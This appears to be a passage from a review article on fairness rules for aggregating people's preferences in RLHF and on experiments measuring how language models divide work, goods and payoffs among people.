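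Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these methods on 2,387 annotators' preferences between model responses, again setting zero at the value of a random choice. Some annotators ended up below zero under the linear rule, under pooled labels, and when every annotator had an equal chance of deciding. Harm floors prevented this, but the average fell as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without large losses for everyone else. Designers who adopt a floor should therefore check who those people are, since the floor protects an unusual preference whether or not it is justified.

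These methods need a good reward estimate for each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that MaxMin-RLHF performs much worse when some groups supply far less data than others. Inferring the groups from people's choices is also difficult. When Aouad and colleagues tried MaxMin-RLHF's sorting algorithm on their personas, sorting them into two groups gave better estimates of average preferences than pooling did, but the estimates got worse again with three or five groups.

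### Answers in proportion to the population

Kim and colleagues take another approach, which doesn't require group labels. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite response, and want the model to give each favourite at least roughly as often as its group's share of the population. If 70% of people favour A and 30% favour B, the model would ideally give A 70% of the time.

The logarithmic rule gives the same split if each person gets 1 unit of benefit from their favourite response and none from the other, and the rule is applied to each person's expected benefit. With the square-root rule, the model would give response A 84% of the time, and with max-min it would do so half the time.

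Proportional methods also limit what a group can gain by lying. Under the condition Kim and colleagues propose, a group can make the model always give its favourite only if it is the whole population. Pooled comparisons alone can't give exact proportionality, because populations with different favourites can produce identical data. Their method finds which group sizes are consistent with the comparisons and guarantees each group a fraction of its share.

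The weakness of strict proportionality is that it counts only people's favourite responses. Suppose a third response, C, is worth 0.9 to everyone but is nobody's favourite. Strict proportionality never gives C, so people in the larger group can expect a value of 0.7 and people in the smaller group 0.3. Every rule in the alpha family would always give C, making both groups better off.

### Experiments that compare the rules

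*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares language models trained on the same data to maximize the plain average of groups' rewards, the lowest reward, or an average whose weights adapted during training. Each model gave a single set of percentages for how people would answer a survey question, and each group's reward measured how close those percentages came to that group's own. The groups were countries in one dataset and US demographic groups in another.

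The adaptive weights favour groups that have scored poorly so far. A group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. For groups scoring 0.7 and 0.8, this ratio matches an alpha of about 7.5, far steeper than the logarithm. Once the rewards are nearly equal, the method goes back to a plain average.

On the country data, the adaptive method had the highest average score and the highest worst-country score for all three models tested. For Gemma-2-2B, those scores were 0.861 and 0.843. Srewa and colleagues also report separate results for Nigeria, Argentina, Egypt, Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and India. Gemma scored between 0.88 and 0.89 for each country, about 0.2 higher than before training. The results on the US data were more mixed. With the smallest model, maximizing the lowest reward produced a higher average than the adaptive method,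 0.823 against 0.780.

Surprisingly, training on the lowest reward often left the worst-off group with less than the adaptive method did. The order of calculation may explain part of this. Training took the minimum across groups for each response, while the evaluation averaged each group's scores over all questions and then took the minimum. A response that one group dislikes therefore gets a low reward in training, even when that group's good results on other questions could make up for it.

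*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also tested maximizing the best-served group's reward. That sometimes raised the average, but the worst-off groups' scores fell sharply.

Neither study tested a logarithmic rule. In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a mixed rule that adds a sum of logarithms to the average. They trained a model to adapt its style to people from different social groups while giving everyone correct answers. The table shows accuracy on StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

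| Test | Objective | Average accuracy | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Average only | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| StereoSet | Average plus logarithms | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Average only | 78.6% | 71.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Average plus logarithms | 80.5% | 80.0% |

Using logarithms helped the worst-off group most and also raised the average. Both were possible because the groups' interests don't conflict here. One group's correct answer takes nothing away from another's. Fairness may not explain the whole gain, because the logarithmic term in the training formula also filters out bad answers by giving very little weight to examples with a value near zero. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

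*GTAlign* (2025) reports that a reward based on the product of the user's and the language model's payoffs produced higher social welfare than one based on a linear combination of them. Because the model is one of the two parties, the result doesn't show how the rule would divide benefits between users.

### Whose feedback should developers collect?

Human labels are expensive, so developers often have another AI system predict what people would choose. Those predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a concave rule to decide which predictions to replace with human labels.

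They measure each person's benefit as one minus the average squared error of that person's labels. The value of asking one more question is then approximately

expected reduction in error × the person's fixed weight × (current benefit + 0.5)^(−alpha)

The method chooses the question with the highest value, updates the person's benefit, and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best possible selection, given the estimates of error.

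The experiments tested the method on simulated people, revealing labels already in the data as if a human had just supplied them. The table shows the results for one collection when up to 20% of the comparisons could be checked. The priority group is a random tenth of the people, who represent users an application is particularly meant to serve.

| How the questions were chosen | Average benefit | Worst-off 10% | Priority group |
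|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| Linear rule, equal weights | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| Alpha = 6, double weight for the priority group | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Most of the improvement came from identifying predictions that were likely to be wrong. With equal weights, raising alpha from 0 to 6 added less than 0.3 percentage points to the benefit of the worst-off tenth in each of the four main collections. Doubling the priority group's weight under the linear rule raised that group's benefit by 9 to 10 points.

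Even with an alpha as high as 6, someone with the average benefit of the worst-off tenth gets only about 25% more weight than someone with the overall average, at the starting levels in the table. The difference is small because people's benefits were close together to begin with, and adding 0.5 to all of them brings their ratios closer to 1. Without the added 0.5, the difference would be about 44%. A designer who wants the curve to have more effect could, for example, set zero at the accuracy of random guessing.

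The choice of rule mattered even less after training. Ding and colleagues trained a language model on each set of labels and tested how well it predicted people's preferences. With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, their method achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of correct labels would have given. But in the two collections where they compared four combinations of alpha and priority weight, results for people in the training data differed by at most 0.13 percentage points on any measure.

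The benefit in this experiment is the accuracy of someone's labels, which isn't the same as how well off that person is. A rich user with unusual tastes may be hard to predict and would then get priority over a poor user with ordinary tastes.

### Can the model just adapt to each user?

If a model can give each person a different answer, it may not need a compromise. In the example with health and legal questions, it could give blunt answers to the large group and cautious answers to the small one. Everyone would get 4 units, and this would score higher than any shared style under every rule in the table. The objection is convincing for tone, length, level of detail and similar features, which mostly affect only the person reading the answer.

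Training a model on one fixed compromise between conflicting preferences can make the model harder to adapt later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that RLHF with a single set of preference weights concentrates a model's output on responses that score well under those weights. Developers can avoid this by keeping a wider range of responses available and choosing among them once they know what the user wants.

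Adapting to each person doesn't work when one decision affects many people. The other datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues studied include preferences about who should receive a donated kidney and where a charity should send food. A model can explain such a decision differently to each person, but it can't give the same kidney to two patients. The same problem arises when a model decides whether to refuse a request that could harm someone outside the conversation, because that person also has an interest in the answer.

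Factual answers shouldn't change to suit the user. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the same model answered 62% of objective questions correctly with the persona of an Obama supporter and 54% with that of a Trump supporter, a gap created by personalization. In their tests, telling a model to ignore the user's background often made accuracy more equal, but it could also make the style of the answers suit people less well.

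Adapting a model to groups instead of individuals leaves some conflicts unresolved. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that developers can train separately for each group if no one belongs to more than one. But a user may be both young and religious, and the two groups may want different answers. The model can give that user only one answer, so it still has to combine the groups' preferences.

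Adapting to individuals avoids that problem but requires data about each of them. Ding and colleagues' model uses each person's profile, but they still had to decide how to divide a limited number of human labels. If an assistant has a thousand conversations with Ana and two with Ben, it will probably suit Ana better, and its developer has to decide how much to spend on learning what Ben wants.

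## How do language models share out benefits when they decide?

Developers can train a model on many people's preferences without giving it a rule for dividing something between them. When users ask the model to split a budget or assign shifts, its answer will still trade one person's benefit against another's. Researchers study these trade-offs by giving models something to divide and recording who gets it.

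### A mayor with twelve workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) test how 20 language models hand out work. Each model plays the mayor of a small town with 12 workers, which are smaller language models of unequal ability. Questions arrive one at a time, and the mayor picks a worker to answer each. If the answer is wrong, the mayor can try another worker. A worker earns a commission for every attempt, right or wrong, so Shi and colleagues measure its welfare by the number of tasks it receives.

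The test has 63 sequences of 50 questions. Each sequence groups questions that the same workers tend to get right, so a mayor who wants correct answers has a reason to keep choosing the same few. Fairness is one minus the Gini coefficient of the task counts, and efficiency is the number of correct answers per unit of computing cost. The overall score is based on the product of the two.

The models scored between 0.415 and 0.637 on fairness and between about 35 and 69 on efficiency. The table shows five of the models, followed by four simple rules that Shi and colleagues ran for comparison.

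| Who or what assigns the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest score of any model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 (fairest model) | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Grok 4 (least efficient model) | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 (least fair model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
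| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Workers with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| One of the six workers with the best returns | 0.534 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

The 20 models' average fairness was 0.5, the same as if six of the 12 workers shared all the tasks equally and the other six got none. Random choice scored higher overall than 15 of the models. Two of the simple rules, one favouring whoever has had the fewest tasks and one favouring the best returns, beat all 20.

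### Are the models utilitarian?

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation and accept severe inequality for the sake of productivity. The models did concentrate the work more than random choice would, but they gained little efficiency by doing so. Compared with random choice, the average model lost more than half as much fairness as the best-returns rule did but gained less than a quarter as much efficiency.

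A mayor who used the best-returns rule in 28 of the sequences and the fewest-tasks rule in the other 35 would have averaged about 0.64 on fairness and about 76 on efficiency, both higher than any model achieved. Each sequence would still be either very equal or very unequal. The models' results therefore aren't the best available under any rule that values both averages, whatever the weights, and part of the concentration was probably just poor allocation.

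The models' choice of workers supports the same conclusion. Each mayor started with a table of the workers' scores on standard tests, and some kept relying on it after they had better information. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each worker had a correlation of 0.88 with those starting scores and only 0.26 with the returns the workers achieved. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. A worker with excellent test scores can still be a bad choice if it is expensive to run.

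The models received only the last three turns of the history, which may have made planning harder. But the feedback after every assignment included each worker's task count and returns so far, so the models had the figures that the simple rules used.

The word "utilitarian" is also doubtful because of how the test measures welfare. If every attempt pays the same commission, the workers' total pay depends only on the number of attempts. A linear rule applied to their pay would then score every split of the same number of tasks equally, while any strictly concave rule would score an even split highest. A mayor who favours the best workers is putting the town's output ahead of the workers' pay, which is different from putting the workers' total benefit ahead of equality among them. The overall score also mixes output with workers' benefits, because it multiplies the efficiency of the answers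 by the equality of the tasks. An equally distributed equivalent has a similar form, but it multiplies the mean benefit by one minus an index of inequality in that same benefit.

The prompt tells the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and the feedback includes the current Gini coefficient, so the test also doesn't show what models do without guidance.

### Shorter answers and social pressure

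Shi and colleagues also limited how much nine of the models could write before choosing a worker. When they allowed only one sentence, average fairness fell from about 0.48 to 0.41. They interpret this as models becoming more utilitarian when they think less. But average efficiency barely changed, from 55 to 54, and it rose for only five of the nine models. Hunyuan-TurboS's fairness fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and its efficiency from 69 to 47. The limit didn't shorten the answers of OpenAI's o3, yet the model's fairness fell by 0.04, so some of these changes may be noise.

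In another experiment, they added one of four kinds of pressure to the prompt and tested ten models. The table shows the average changes.

| What the prompt added | Change in fairness | Change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for equal distributions | +0.08 | −7.3 |
| Penalties for high inequality | +0.08 | −6.3 |
| Evidence and appeals to social norms | +0.03 | −2.7 |
| Fairness presented as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.0 |

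Some models responded much more strongly than others. The threat of penalties raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness from 0.48 to 0.70 and cut its efficiency by about a quarter. The offer of rewards improved DeepSeek-V3 on both measures, so it had not previously been making the best trade-off it could.

### Dividing goods when people have answered too

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compares language models with people using ten division problems from a 2007 study of human choices. Hosseini and Khanna gave each problem 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One problem is to divide three items and 5 units of money among three people, where each unit of money is worth the same to everyone.

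| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Giving item 1 to the first person, item 2 to the second and item 3 to the third produces benefits of 45, 40 and 45. If the second person also gets the money, everyone has 45, for a total of 135. The linear rule would instead give items 1 and 3 to the third person, which raises the total to 140 but leaves the first person with at most 5. The equal division scores highest under the square root, the logarithm and max-min, and under any other alpha above about 0.1. People chose it 55% of the time, GPT-4o 8%, Gemini 2%, and the other two models never.

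A preference for the largest total might explain some of the models' answers, but it can coexist with a preference for equality. *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality* describes a 2026 experiment in which 246 parents divided resources between children. Parents who always maximized the total still often picked the most equal division when several divisions had the same total.

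Hosseini and Khanna found that GPT-4o and Claude were much more likely to choose an equal division from a menu than to propose one. In one problem without money, a third of people proposed the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and Claude never did, but both picked it more than 80% of the time when it appeared on a menu. Gemini and Llama rarely chose equal divisions even from a menu. Judging by their explanations, the models found proposing harder because they often handed out items one at a time to whoever valued each most, which tends to produce a large total, and because they made errors when comparing values.

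Newer models still differ from people, at least when they judge their own share. For *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four pirates dividing ten items and asked whether they accepted their share or wanted to swap. The models' answers matched those of 150 people shown the same cases between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent model, matched 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. The models were more likely than people to accept swaps that helped someone and hurt nobody. Some people also accepted swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, but the models almost never did. These results are better evidence of how a model behaves as a recipient than of how it would divide things among others.

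### Games in which the rules agree

Many safety tests use two-player games, but these often can't show which aggregation rule a model follows. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios involving risks such as military escalation. The models failed to take the socially best action in 39% of cases. However, the best outcome was the same under the linear, max-min and Nash rules in 90% of the scenarios.

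The three rules agree because of how the games' payoffs are structured. In a typical Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Mutual cooperation has the largest total, the highest minimum and the largest product. A model that betrays its partner therefore goes against all three rules, perhaps because it is pursuing its own payoff or expects betrayal.

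The rules disagreed only in about two fifths of the scenarios for Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. Suppose the players get 6 each if both give way, but one gets 10 and the other 2 if only one does. The linear rule ranks these outcomes equally, while the other two rules prefer 6 each. A model that favours 6 each is consistent with all three rules even in this case.

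Games in which only one player chooses can better distinguish between aggregation rules. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* reports a set of these games in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to favour the larger total, while Llama 3 70B tended to favour its own payoff. In one of the games, 52% of human players had chosen 400 each over an option with a larger total.

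The type of test can also change the apparent preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates how much weight Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each gave to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, the gap between the two and the environment, while allowing for mistakes and short-sighted planning. In one-off choices, with no instructions about what to value, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's payoffs and almost none to the gap. For money, that is close to the linear rule. In games of up to five rounds, they gave almost all the weight to their own payoff and still almost none to the gap.

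### Working out alpha from choices

A better test would ask a model to divide something among other people, at several different exchange rates. Suppose it divides the tutoring service's 100 hours by giving 70 to Ana, who gains 4 units an hour to Ben's 1, and 30 to Ben. Her benefit is then 9.3 times his, and the share formula turns that ratio into an alpha:

alpha = log 4 / log 9.3 = 0.62

*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) uses an equivalent formula, with log 2 in place of log 4, for MBA students dividing income between two other people. Keeping the students' own income out of the decision avoided a problem in an earlier study, where law students divided money between themselves and someone else. In that study, 78% put their own income first, which made it hard to tell a preference for efficiency from self-interest.

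One answer can't show that a model follows a rule, because a single split can fit some alpha even if the model has no rule. If Ana gained only 2 units an hour, an alpha of 0.62 would predict about 60 hours for her. If the model gave her 70 hours again, its alpha would appear to be 0.45, so no single alpha would fit both answers.

A habit of splitting everything evenly is harder to detect. Giving each student 50 hours implies an alpha of 1 at every exchange rate, so the habit looks the same as the logarithmic rule. The two can be told apart when the students start at different levels. In the earlier example, where Ben starts at 10 and Ana starts at 40 and gains twice as much per hour, the logarithmic rule gives Ben 15 of the 20 hours, while an even split would give him 10.

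*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimated this kind of curve for GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. The model divided 100 points between itself and another person at 25 different exchange rates, and the researchers repeated the exercise 100 times. The fitted curve has an alpha of 0.48, close to a square root, compared with 0.67 for human participants. The model also gave its own payoff about the same weight as the other person's, while people weighted their own nearly three times as heavily as the other person's.

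But those figures depended on how the question was worded. The original prompt stated how many units of payoff one point bought. When the prompt stated how many points one unit cost, the model's consistency score fell from 0.997 to 0.698, where 1 means some sensible preference could explain every choice. The model even tended to buy more of a payoff as its price rose. Chen and colleagues judged the choices too inconsistent to estimate a curve from. They suggest that the model fell back on even splits, a common phrase in its training data, when the question looked unfamiliar.

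Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar weakness when they estimated how twelve models weigh risk against return. The models ranked investments fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed when the researchers reordered the options or added one that was clearly worse. This is a problem for estimating alpha because the most informative questions are the ones on which a model is close to indifferent. A careful test would vary the order and wording and report how much the estimate changes.

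*What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) estimates people's inequality aversion at 0.34 to 0.80, depending on how satisfied they are with their own lives. A model with a stable alpha of 1/2 would fall within that range, though the comparison means little unless both tests measure benefits in the same way.

A designer who wants a particular alpha can't rely on describing it in words. Abels and colleagues told their models how much to value different outcomes, then estimated the weights from the models' choices. The models followed extreme instructions closely. When told to care only about reducing the gap between payoffs, they gave that goal an average weight of 0.98 out of 1 in the games. But instructions to give payoffs a third or a half of the total weight had almost the same effect, with average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Moderate inequality aversion needs an intermediate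 setting like these, so it may be safer to have the model estimate the benefits and let ordinary software apply the curve.
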